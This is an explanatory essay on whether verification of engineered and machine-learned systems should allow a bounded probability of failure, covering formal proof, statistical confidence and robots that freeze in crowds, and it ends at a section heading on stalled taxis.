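# Should the verification of engineered and learned systems allow a bounded probability of failure?

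## What a verification target is, and what it means to allow for failure

Verification means checking a system against a stated requirement. Engineers verify flight controls, computer chips and pacemakers, and increasingly also software that has learned its behaviour from data. A requirement can forbid a failure outright, so the engineer must show that it never happens. It can also allow the failure up to some small probability, so the engineer must show that the true probability is below that limit. People who build, regulate and study these systems disagree about which kind of requirement to set, and driverless vehicles and machine learning have made the disagreement more pressing.

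### Verification, validation and certification

NASA's guidance for systems engineers distinguishes verification from validation. Verification answers the question "Was the end product realized right?", while validation answers "Was the right end product realized?" NASA writes its requirements as sentences containing the word "shall", and its engineers verify a product by showing, through test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, that it meets each of them. Validation checks the product against the customer's needs in the place where it will be used. A lift whose doors close four seconds after they open, as its specification requires, passes verification. It fails validation if it stands in a nursing home where few residents can get through the doors in that time.

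Certification is an audit in which engineers give an authority the evidence from verification and other work, and the authority decides whether the design may go into use. The authority can refuse a system that has passed every check, for instance because the requirements were too weak.

The verification target is the exact claim that verification must establish. A small example will help to show how much such a claim contains. A driverless shuttle bus has to turn across oncoming traffic at a junction without lights. Its sensors estimate the position and speed of each approaching car, and its controller decides from moment to moment whether to go or to wait. The designers are considering two rules:

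- Rule A: the shuttle turns only if a collision is impossible.
- Rule B: the shuttle turns if the probability of a collision is at most ε, where ε (epsilon) is some small number that the designers or a regulator have fixed in advance.

Neither rule is yet precise enough for anyone to verify.

### The three parts of a verified claim

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to formal verification, the branch of verification that works by mathematical proof: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property the system should have. A program called a verifier searches for a proof and returns yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run of the system that ends in a violation of the property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative guarantees, uses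 much the same scheme and calls its parts a safety specification, a world model and a verifier.

A complete verification claim consists of a property, a model with its assumptions, and a strength, because the result need not be a plain yes or no. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that the property holds for every input or disturbance the model allows. A probabilistic guarantee is a proof or statistical result that the property fails with at most a stated probability, under a stated distribution of circumstances.

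A case from air traffic shows how the parts of a verification target depend on one another. *Formalizing Probabilistic Safety Claims*, by Herencia-Zapana, Hagen and Narkawicz, studies an algorithm that warns a pilot when another aircraft is on course to come within five nautical miles during the next few minutes. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed and the algorithm has their exact positions and velocities, it can be right every time. Real aircraft get this information from satellite positioning, which has errors, and from radio messages sent once a second, some of which are lost. Once the model includes random errors and lost messages, the algorithm can no longer be right every time. The paper instead runs the algorithm with a slightly larger safety zone and a longer look ahead, and claims that when the algorithm reports no conflict, the probability that the aircraft are nevertheless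 in conflict lies within a given range. The more realistic model forced a change in the strength of the claim, while the property hardly changed.

Worst-case guarantees depend just as heavily on their models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as providing a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". Under Rule A, for example, if the model allows an oncoming car to travel at any speed, no gap in the traffic is long enough and the shuttle never turns. If the model caps the speed at, say, twice the legal limit, a long gap suffices, but the proof doesn't cover drivers who go faster. "Impossible" in Rule A therefore means impossible for the drivers the designers chose to include. Rule B also needs assumptions about how often drivers speed, look away or brake late at this junction, and a figure from a quiet suburb may be wrong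 beside a motorway exit.

Formal verification has usually handled unknown environments cautiously, by allowing for more behaviour than can really occur. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this works for autonomous vehicles in rush-hour traffic, where it would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless. They suggest that designers find assumptions the vehicle can monitor on the road, so that it can detect when its guarantee no longer holds.

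A real vehicle also combines guarantees of both strengths. Suppose engineers prove that the shuttle's controller never begins a turn that ends in a collision, provided that the sensors place each car within half a metre of its true position. That is a worst-case guarantee for the controller. But a neural network interprets the camera images, and *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a series of workshops on autonomous systems, holds that such perception modules can only be verified statistically. The strongest claim engineers can justify for the whole shuttle is therefore probabilistic, however good the proof for the controller. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes combining such guarantees across larger systems as an open problem. It also notes that worst-case guarantees offer strong assurance but are hard to obtain for large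 systems, while probabilistic ones are more feasible but may miss rare events and break down when the inputs drift away from the assumed distribution.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

Computer scientists sort properties into two classes. A safety property is an assertion that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is an assertion that something good eventually happens. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a blog post on a language for specifying systems, uses traffic lights as an example. The safety property is that the north-south and east-west lights are never green together, and the liveness property is that a red light eventually turns green. A broken signal that stays red forever violates the liveness property.

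Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. A system violates a safety property at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property, defined formally as a set of possible runs of a system, is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. "Safety" in this technical sense also covers properties whose violation need not harm anyone, such as the property that a computer's clock never runs backwards.

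For the shuttle, "never collides" is the safety property and "eventually completes the turn" the liveness property. The newsletter Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020) draws attention to an awkward consequence, which is that a system that just sits there and does nothing satisfies all its safety properties. A shuttle parked at the junction for good obeys Rule A perfectly. If it stays there because every available turn would break its rule, it is in a deadlock, in the broad sense of the word that also takes in robots and vehicles that freeze. (Programmers use the word more narrowly, for a state in which no part of a system can do anything at all.)

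"Eventually" is a weak requirement, since a shuttle that turns after a week has met it. Passengers want a deadline, and adding one changes the class of the property. "Turns within two minutes of arriving" fails at an identifiable moment, so it is formally a safety property, as Computer Things points out for time limits in general. A shuttle can't meet a target that includes a deadline by standing still, and in heavy traffic it may be impossible for any controller to meet both the deadline and Rule A.

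### The failure bound and the confidence in it

The failure bound, ε, is the largest probability of failure that the target allows. It needs a unit: per hour, per demand (each time a system such as an emergency brake has to act) or per task. At one failure per 1,000 tasks, a machine that does ten tasks a year fails about once a century on average, while one that does a thousand tasks a day fails about once a day.

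Confidence is separate from the failure bound and measures how sure the evidence makes us that the true failure probability lies below it. In the claim that a warehouse robot has "at most one failure in 1,000 tasks, with 95% confidence", the 95% describes the strength of the evidence, not how often the robot succeeds. A tester could support this claim by running the robot through many independent tasks, typical of its later work, and observing no failures. A robot that fails with probability 1 in 1,000 on each task completes *n* tasks without failure with probability 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995. After 2,995 tasks without failure, the tester can therefore make the claim, in the sense that a robot with a failure probability at or above the bound would pass this test less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence in the same bound, the tester needs 4,603 tasks without failure.

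For the same evidence, a tester can claim a lower failure rate by accepting less confidence. The record of 2,995 clean tasks supports a bound of about one in 650 at 99% confidence, one in 1,000 at 95%, or one in 3,000 at 63%. A bound quoted without its confidence level is therefore close to meaningless. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, without giving a confidence level. The record supports that bound with only 63% confidence, because a vehicle with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of a clean million miles. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million clean miles.

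There is also no limit on how high the failure rate could be if the claim is one of the wrong ones. Someone who treats the 95% as a degree of belief, and knows nothing more about the other 5%, has to allow that the robot might fail every time in those cases. The probability that the next task fails could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%, which is some fifty times the bound. The same problem arises with a bound of zero, because an engineer may have a proof that a failure never occurs under the model and still be only fairly confident that the model fits the world.

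### Chance and ignorance

Engineers call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatory and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. Most structures involve both, as Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. The wind on a building varies by chance, for example, but engineers use historical records to estimate how it varies, and longer records improve the estimate.

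Whether the next driver at the junction brakes is a matter of chance. How often the shuttle's camera misses a grey car in fog is fixed, but the designers do not yet know the rate. Roughly, ε limits the first kind of uncertainty and confidence describes the second.

Chance and ignorance can be separated only roughly, because the line between them depends on the model. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, yet *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance. Likewise, a shuttle that measures only speed has to treat a driver's intention to turn off before the junction as chance, but one that also reads indicator lights can partly predict it. The collision probability in Rule B therefore depends partly on the shuttle, and better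 sensors change it even if the traffic stays the same.

More testing does not always reduce uncertainty, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which an unknown two-way switch affects the outcome only for an input that never appears in ordinary data. No amount of ordinary data reveals the switch's setting, but a single observation of that input does. Similarly, a million turns without error in dry weather may not show how a shuttle will handle snow.

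Some writers think the division matters less than engineers suppose. *It's all in your head* (2026) argues that every probability is a rational degree of belief, even when the uncertainty comes from chance. We can accept this and still distinguish ε from confidence, because another year of tests may greatly raise our confidence without making the shuttle any safer.

### Three questions and five positions

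The dispute over Rule A and Rule B mixes three questions: whether the target should include a failure bound above zero, if so, what should determine its size, and whether anyone can show that a system meets it. A person can favour a bound in principle and still disbelieve every claim to have met a very small one. *Assured Autonomy* describes how the last question can become circular, because nobody should deploy autonomous systems at scale without assurance, but complete assurance would require deploying them at scale.

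Five positions have formed around these questions, and they do not all address the same one.

- Defenders of proof without allowance want worst-case guarantees under openly stated assumptions, with no permitted rate of failure.
- Defenders of a stated bound reply that a system which may take no risk can end up taking no action, as robots do when they freeze in a crowd, and that an explicit ε is better than a hidden one.
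- A third group would have engineers prove blameless conduct, meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident through its own fault, though others may still run into it.
- Those who reason from costs and benefits would lower the bound until further safety costs more than it is worth, and would ask for a justification of that kind even for aviation's familiar one in a billion per flight hour.
- Their critics object that nobody is entitled to accept a risk of death, or put a price on it, on behalf of the people who will bear it.

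## The case for proof with no allowance for failure

People who want proof with no permitted rate of failure usually begin by distinguishing software from physical parts. Steel bolts corrode, and two bolts from the same factory are never quite alike, so an engineer can sensibly predict that one in so many thousand will break within a year. Programs do not wear out. Every copy is identical and does the same thing each time it receives the same inputs in the same starting state. A program either meets its specification on every input or fails to meet it on at least one. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program proof, urged programmers in *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988) to say "error" instead of "bug", because "bug" makes a program with a single mistake sound almost correct when it is simply wrong.

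On this view, a failure rate describes the inputs that a program happens to receive. Intel's 1994 Pentium processor, for example, divided numbers using a built-in table that lacked a few entries, so certain divisions always came out slightly wrong. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet the error once every 27,000 years, while IBM estimated that it could happen once every 24 days. Every chip had the same fault, and the estimates differed by a factor of about 400,000 because the companies made different assumptions about which divisions users would perform.

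Tests reveal less about software than about physical structures. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a committee of US experts, points out that physical behaviour is mostly continuous, so a few measurements support wide conclusions. A beam that holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes will hold fifteen, but a program that handles the inputs 10 and 20 correctly may still fail on 15.

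An attacker who finds the input that triggers a fault can cause it on demand, even if ordinary users would meet it only once in a century. A probability bound for ordinary use does not cover this case, because the attacker chooses the inputs, but a proof over all inputs does. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves a small operating-system kernel correct under a model in which user programs can do anything, so the theorem holds for malicious programs too.

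### How small allowances accumulate

Suppose that a system takes a million steps and that its target allows each step to fail with a probability of one in a million. If the steps fail independently, each succeeds with probability 0.999999, and all of them succeed with probability

0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368.

The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − 0.368, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to one in a thousand, the designer could allow each step a failure probability of only about one in a billion. A proof that no step can fail avoids this problem because it rules out failure in a sequence of any length.

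The arithmetic is correct, but it counts against bounds per step more than against bounds in general, because a designer can set a bound for the system's whole life and divide it among the steps. The 63% also assumes that failures are independent. If one rare condition makes all the steps fail together, the chance of any failure over the whole run is still only one in a million. A designer who doesn't know how the failures are related can add up the probabilities for the steps to get an upper limit, which is safe but often pessimistic. Even so, long-running systems need extremely small bounds for each step, and somebody has to find evidence for them.

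### Whether a permitted rate weakens the search for faults

A permitted failure rate may also weaken engineers' incentive to fix the faults they find. Under a bound of one in a million, a tester who discovers a failing input that occurs once in ten million runs can close the report and leave the fault in the product. That input would be a counterexample if no failures were allowed, and engineers could not prove the property without removing the fault. However, engineers can respond to a failed proof by weakening the property instead of repairing the system. The ACAS Xu case below includes an example of each response.

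Defenders of stated bounds can add that some failures matter more than others. The National Research Council gives the example of a railway signal for which a false "stop" once in 10,000 hours might be tolerable, but a false "go" only once in 100 million hours. Although the Council explains in the same report why software is unlike a bolt, it asks developers to state such figures, because users depend on the whole system in its surroundings, which vary by chance.

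### What proofs have achieved

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Klein and colleagues verified seL4, a deliberately small kernel of 8,700 lines of C code. They wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, then a more detailed one that included the data structures, and finally the C code. They proved that each later version can do only what the one before it permits. Under their assumptions, the kernel therefore never crashes or enters an endless loop, and malformed requests cannot subvert it.

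The proof was 200,000 lines long. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified, since the proof left out the code that starts the kernel. The work took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the proof for this kernel and the rest into tools that others could reuse. NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the group worked, put the cost of the proof at $6 million. A demanding security certification would have cost $87 million, by an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line. Both figures come from the people who did the proof, and the $87 million is only a rough estimate.

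Student projects and work on a second processor type had found 16 defects in the code before the C proof began in earnest. The proof found another 144. Most were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Keeping a proof up to date also takes a lot of work. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year because the feature disturbed assumptions throughout it. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, and that a separate tool now checks that the compiler's output matches the C code. The carmaker NIO uses the kernel in electric cars. But Heiser also says the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so one ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work, and mainstream operating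 systems have tens of millions of lines of code.

Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into processor instructions. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) reports a proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, three-quarters of them proof. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) later tested CompCert and other compilers with millions of random programs and found errors in every one. CompCert's wrong translations came from parts that the proof did not cover. After Leroy's team fixed them, tests using six years of processor time found no more.

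### Neural networks, in 2017 and now

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which worried them because certified flight computers have little memory. Researchers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. They then had to show that no input could produce dangerous advice. Simulated encounters could not show this, because a fault may lie between the tested points.

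Each network has 300 ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A solver could check every combination of units being on or off, but there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that puts off choosing between on and off. It looks for an input that breaks the property, temporarily allowing a unit's input and output to violate the ReLU rule. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits the problem into on and off cases only when repeated repairs fail. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no such input exists. The paper also proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in the worst case.

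Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It held for 41 of the 45 networks, after about four and a half days of computing in total, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. Another property failed on an input where the network disagreed with the original table, and the team said that retraining would correct this. A third failed on 35 networks. The team judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so it dropped the property instead of changing the networks.

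These results are now mostly of historical interest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest that still includes the ACAS Xu properties but allows 116 seconds for each question. Some of the other tasks involve much larger networks:

| Network | Parameters | What a tool must prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
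| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Properties over whole regions of flight conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels of one image do not alter its label |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one image do not alter its label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values of one image do not alter its label |

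The table lists the tasks that were set, including any that the tools failed to solve. The contestants voted on which tasks to put in the main track, and VGG-16 did not get enough votes. The largest conventional image classifiers in the main track have between 2.5 and 7.4 million parameters. This suggests that current tools can handle networks of up to a few million parameters in minutes, and only for a small neighbourhood around one picture at a time. Parameter counts are a rough guide, because a large network with only a few inputs can be easier to verify than a small one with thousands. The only language task uses networks of about 4,000 parameters to classify sentences that a much larger model has already turned into numbers, and the proof does not cover that larger model. For larger networks, one team's tool uses a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

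Tools can now verify larger networks, but what they prove has not advanced as much. The ACAS Xu properties concern how an aircraft should behave. Proving that a picture keeps its label if each pixel changes slightly establishes much less, because the label may be wrong and the proof covers no other picture. Nobody has written a formal specification of "pedestrian", so nobody can prove, with zero allowance for failure, that a camera system recognizes pedestrians correctly.

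### Two old objections

The best-known attack on program proof is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, discussed it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. Proofs of programs never earn this kind of trust, they argued, because they are long and dull and nobody reads them.

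The prediction about readers was right, since few people will read a stack of paper half a metre high, but proof checkers have weakened the conclusion. The software that Klein and colleagues used can write out each proof in a form that a small, independent program checks step by step, so people need to trust only the checker and the specification. Written in the same notation, the specification of seL4 is a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis still have a point about specifications, which need human readers because no program can check that a specification expresses what people want.

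James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) raised a different objection. Logic can settle what follows from the definition of an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and we can learn only by observation whether the machine behaves as the axioms assume. Fetzer concluded that proof could never guarantee how a running program performs, even in theory. Many computer scientists replied angrily that they had never claimed otherwise. As a matter of logic, Fetzer was right, and the builders of verified systems now say much the same. Klein and colleagues write that verification "can never be absolute". Heiser notes that seL4's guarantees would not hold in the face of buggy hardware, radiation, or Rowhammer, an attack in which rapid memory accesses corrupt neighbouring data. The seL4 proofs also apply only to a single processor core,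 and the version for mixed real-time tasks still lacks a complete proof.

Faults in and around verified systems follow the pattern Fetzer described. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that came with proofs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. Verification tools can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that it did not guarantee sound results. The 2025 competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and includes one set of tasks in which every property is false, to catch verifiers that "prove" them.

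The specification is another weak point. In 1993 an Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy wind and slid on a wet runway. Its software blocked reverse thrust until both main landing gears were compressed, which its designers took as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. That condition was not met for nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the runway in a fatal crash. The software met its specification flawlessly, according to the National Research Council, so a proof that it met the specification would have succeeded.

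ACAS Xu had a similar gap. The 2017 properties concerned a network's advice at a single moment, while the system is meant to avoid collisions over a whole encounter. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters and found some that end in a collision, even under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, pilots who follow advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight.

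### What a conditional proof is worth

Defenders of proof reply that a conditional guarantee still removes a whole class of faults. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that a complete list of assumptions reduces what must be trusted from thousands of lines of code to a few small, specific points. seL4's *Verified Configurations* names some of the gaps, such as the kernel's boot process. The test results for CompCert support the reply, as do those of Fonseca and colleagues, who found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered. Correcting a faulty assumption also corrects it for every input, whereas a fix for a failed test may cover only that case.

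The reply works less well for a machine that moves through the world. The shuttle at its junction needs assumptions about other drivers, whereas a kernel needs them about a processor with a published manual. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) calls the difference between the designers' model and the real environment the "reality gap" and considers it arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying such machines. The monitoring that Seshia and colleagues suggest can narrow the gap, but a warning helps only if it comes early enough to act on.

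An engineer who has a proof may still doubt its model, and some assessors even estimate the probability that a program is perfect. This doubt does not always accumulate with each step, as per-step allowances for failure do. If the only worry is that the specification is mistaken, running the system for a million more steps does not change the probability of that mistake. Memory errors from radiation, however, occur by chance and add up over time, so the physical machine cannot meet a target of zero probability of failure.

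It is therefore plausible to demand zero probability of failure where designers can write an exact specification and control the conditions, and to accept some probability elsewhere. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a robot that inspects a nuclear store. It uses one tool to check the logic of the robot's controller in every run the model allows, and another to calculate the probabilities of different mission outcomes. If the radiation exceeds a set threshold, the controller must halt the robot, which then waits for someone to fetch it.

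## The case for a stated bound: a system that may take no risk can stop acting

Halting is a good response for the robot in the nuclear store because it blocks nobody there. But a shuttle bus that halts at a busy junction holds up traffic and its passengers, and the next driver may run into it. People who favour a stated failure bound usually have machines like the bus in mind.

### The argument in steps

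Since a parked machine satisfies any rule against causing collisions, designers add that the machine must eventually arrive. Verification then has to establish that some policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every situation, meets both requirements whatever the other road users do. If W is the set of all the behaviour that the model allows them, the worst-case target reads:

*There is a policy π such that, for every w in W, the machine arrives and never collides.*

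The larger W is, the harder this becomes. W may be so large that every policy that moves the machine leads to a collision for some w. A machine that stays still never arrives, so no policy meets the target and the machine is deadlocked.

A failure bound offers a way out. The engineer replaces the set W with a probability distribution over what other people may do, and looks for the policy that solves this problem:

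*maximise P(arrive) over all policies π, subject to P(collision) ≤ ε.*

Engineers call the condition on P(collision) a chance constraint. Under this constraint, a reckless driver who appears once in a million turns adds at most one in a million to the collision probability, whereas the worst-case target rules the policy out because such a driver is possible.

Designers can also avoid the deadlock by making W smaller, for example by assuming that oncoming cars stay below a certain speed. Defenders of stated bounds reply that this assumption also allows for failure but leaves its probability unstated. Even if the vehicle watches for drivers who exceed that speed, assessing its safety still requires knowing how often they do so.

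A bound does not guarantee that the machine will move. Standing still may satisfy the chance constraint even though it gives the machine no chance of arriving. If the least risky way across a junction carries a collision probability of one in a million, and ε is one in ten million, the machine stays where it is, just as it would if the target allowed no failures.

### The shuttle with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. The shuttle needs five seconds to turn. Oncoming cars travel at 50 km/h and pass at random, one every five seconds on average. Under Rule A, the shuttle may turn only if no car could reach it within those five seconds, even at 100 km/h, the highest speed the model allows. A car at that speed covers in five seconds the distance a car at 50 km/h covers in ten, so the shuttle has to wait for a ten-second gap.

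When cars pass at random, one every *m* seconds on average, the average wait for a gap of *T* seconds is *m*(e^(*T*/*m*) − 1) − *T*. The wait therefore grows exponentially with the gap:

| Highest speed the model allows | Gap needed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 5 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 100 km/h | 10 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 150 km/h | 15 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 300 km/h | 30 seconds | 33 minutes |
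| No limit | None is long enough | Forever |

These waits assume that the shuttle's sensors have unlimited range. If they reach only 200 metres, a car just out of range could arrive within five seconds if it travels faster than 144 km/h. A model that allows such speeds rules out every turn, even on an empty road, because the sensors can't exclude a car just beyond their range.

Rule B, with ε set at one in ten million per turn, lets the shuttle make the turn. If one driver in 100,000 exceeds 100 km/h on this road, and one in 100 of those would fail to brake or swerve, a shuttle that takes ten-second gaps has a collision probability of at most one in ten million per turn. It waits 22 seconds on average. It behaves exactly as it would under Rule A with a limit of 100 km/h, but Rule B also gives a figure for the remaining risk.

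With 1,000 shuttles making 100 turns a day each, the fleet makes 36.5 million turns a year. Rule B permits a one-in-ten-million chance of collision per turn, or an expected 3.65 collisions a year, so an operator who adopts it should plan for several. If every turn carried exactly the permitted risk and the turns were independent, only about one year in 38 would pass without a collision.

Waiting has risks too. Suppose a shuttle that declines a turn waits before taking another route, and the probability that another vehicle hits it from behind during the wait is two in ten million. A fleet that declined every turn would then expect 7.3 collisions a year, twice as many as Rule B permits, so declining would be riskier than turning.

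The comparison depends on what it counts. Most low-speed rear-end collisions are less serious than a car hitting the side of a bus, and if the collision in the turn does more than twice as much harm, declining the turn is safer. A shuttle that stays in its depot has neither kind of collision, but its passengers still have to travel somehow. The comparison also depends on the wording of the rule, because Rule B limits only the risk of the turn itself. A rule that limited the risk of any collision to one in ten million would forbid waiting too.

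### How planners add up risk

Axelrod and Shimanuki, in *Efficient Motion Planning under Obstacle Uncertainty with Local Dependencies*, study robots that know only roughly where the obstacles are. They call a path ε-safe if the probability that it hits any obstacle is at most ε. A planner that must respect this bound needs to estimate the collision probability of each path it considers.

Adding up the estimated risks at points along a path, as a designer can for the steps of a long-running system, can give a total that is far too high, because a robot that would hit a box at one point would probably hit the same box at the next. Axelrod and Shimanuki give an example of a path whose true risk is 20% but whose summed risk exceeds 100%. Dividing the path more finely raises the sum without changing the true risk. By this method, even a robot that stays still would eventually be counted as certain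 to collide.

A better method draws a "shadow" around each obstacle, a region that contains the obstacle with a chosen probability. If a robot stays out of every shadow, its total risk is at most the sum of the probabilities that each obstacle lies outside its shadow. But the planner still has to divide ε among the obstacles. If each gets an equal share, the shadows on either side of a passage may overlap and close it. The planner can reopen it by accepting more risk from one obstacle and less from the other.

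No known method quickly finds the least risky path in every case. Axelrod and Shimanuki's algorithm is fast when the linked risks lie close together along the path. In their tests on robot manipulation and driving, a simple version of it found the best path every time. Better calculation therefore removes some freezing without raising ε.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

Robotics researchers encountered this deadlock in practice before driverless taxis became common. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a "freezing robot" problem, in which a crowd becomes so complex that the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. People walk through such crowds all the time, so a way through usually exists.

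Many researchers blamed uncertain predictions when robots froze in crowds. A simple predictor's estimate of a pedestrian's position becomes less certain with each second it looks ahead, until the places where someone might be cover the whole floor. The usual remedies were better models of how each person walks, or an artificial limit on the uncertainty. Trautman and Krause argued that neither addresses the main cause. In one of their experiments, a planner with reduced uncertainty was still highly overcautious.

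Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), supports this with a proof about a planner that knows exactly where everyone will walk but treats those paths as fixed. The planner chooses the route that minimizes a combination of length and collision penalties. Each extra person takes up more of the floor, so this minimum rises as the crowd grows, until no free route is left. The problem exists even without uncertainty, which makes it worse by spreading each person's predicted position over more of the floor. Three people walking shoulder to shoulder can be enough to send such a robot on a long detour, even if they would willingly step aside.

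According to Trautman and Krause, planners freeze because they ignore how people in a crowd make room for one another. Their own planner predicts the movements of the robot and the pedestrians together, expecting all of them to adjust. It does not assume that everyone will give way to the robot, which Trautman thought would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. If someone shows no sign of making room, the evidence gradually outweighs the planner's expectation that they will, and the robot goes around them.

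They tested the idea on a recording of pedestrians entering and leaving a building. Trautman's thesis reports ten runs on a similar recording, in which each planner had the same start and goal as a real pedestrian. Path lengths averaged 378 pixels of the video image for the pedestrians, 370 for the cooperative planner, and 403 for a planner without a model of cooperation. Despite its longer paths, the planner without the model came within 13 pixels of a person, roughly the width of a person's shoulders, in two of the ten runs. The cooperative planner came that close in one. However, the people in the recording could not react to a simulated robot, so the test showed only that the cooperative planner anticipated the gaps that a real person had opened.

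Trautman then ran a robot through a university dining hall at lunchtime for 488 runs, with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second. He followed the robot and stopped it when it was within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision. He counted a run as unsafe if he had to stop the robot. The planner without a cooperation model was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, and the best cooperative planner in 19% of 108. The planner without a cooperation model was overcautious, which made it more dangerous because it tended to creep along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. Trautman knew which planner he hoped would win and also decided when to stop the robot, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated, but that alone is unlikely to explain a more than threefold difference.

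One planner in the dining hall had a bound on collision probability. It evaluated several speeds, discarded any with an estimated probability above 0.3, and stood still if none was left. It was inadequate in crowds denser than about 0.55 people per square metre. A 30% limit is very high by the standards of road traffic, but it did not make up for the planner ignoring how people would respond.

### When stopping is no escape

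In the deadlock argument so far, standing still has counted as safe, but a moving machine cannot always stop in time. A robot is in what robotics researchers call an inevitable collision state if everything it can do eventually leads to a collision. A car heading for a wall ten metres away at 100 km/h is in such a state, because it can neither brake nor steer in time to avoid the wall. A machine that must never collide has to stay out of all such states, which is a stricter requirement than avoiding contact from moment to moment.

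Bekris's *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States* explains that working out exactly which states make a collision inevitable is infeasible, because it would mean checking infinitely many plans, each of infinite length. Planners instead check a few escape manoeuvres, such as braking as hard as possible. If one of them avoids every obstacle for good, the state is safe. Otherwise, the planner treats the state as unsafe, even though an untried manoeuvre might have worked. This keeps the guarantee sound but forbids some safe states, so the system is more likely to freeze.

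If obstacles never move, braking is the only escape manoeuvre the planner needs. If they can move, whether a state is an inevitable collision state depends on their future paths, which nobody knows for pedestrians and drivers. If the model includes every physically possible movement, even a parked shuttle may be in an inevitable collision state, since a lorry could be heading for it faster than it can pull away. A requirement never to collide is then impossible to meet on a public road, whether or not the shuttle moves.

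Bekris describes a common fallback, in which the robot assumes that something may be moving at the edge of its view and drives slowly enough to stop before meeting it. Others can still hit the robot, but only once it has stopped. Rules based on blame, the subject of the next section, develop this idea. The alternative is to estimate the probability of a later collision. Althoff (2013), in *Safety Assessment for Motion Planning in Uncertain and Dynamic Environments*, does this for the time after the robot's current plan ends. He also shows that a robot that can change its route as it learns more has a lower collision probability than one that commits to the best fixed route. An engineer who calculates risk for fixed routes may therefore reject journeys that a more flexible robot could make within the same ε.

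### Stalled taxis in San Francisco

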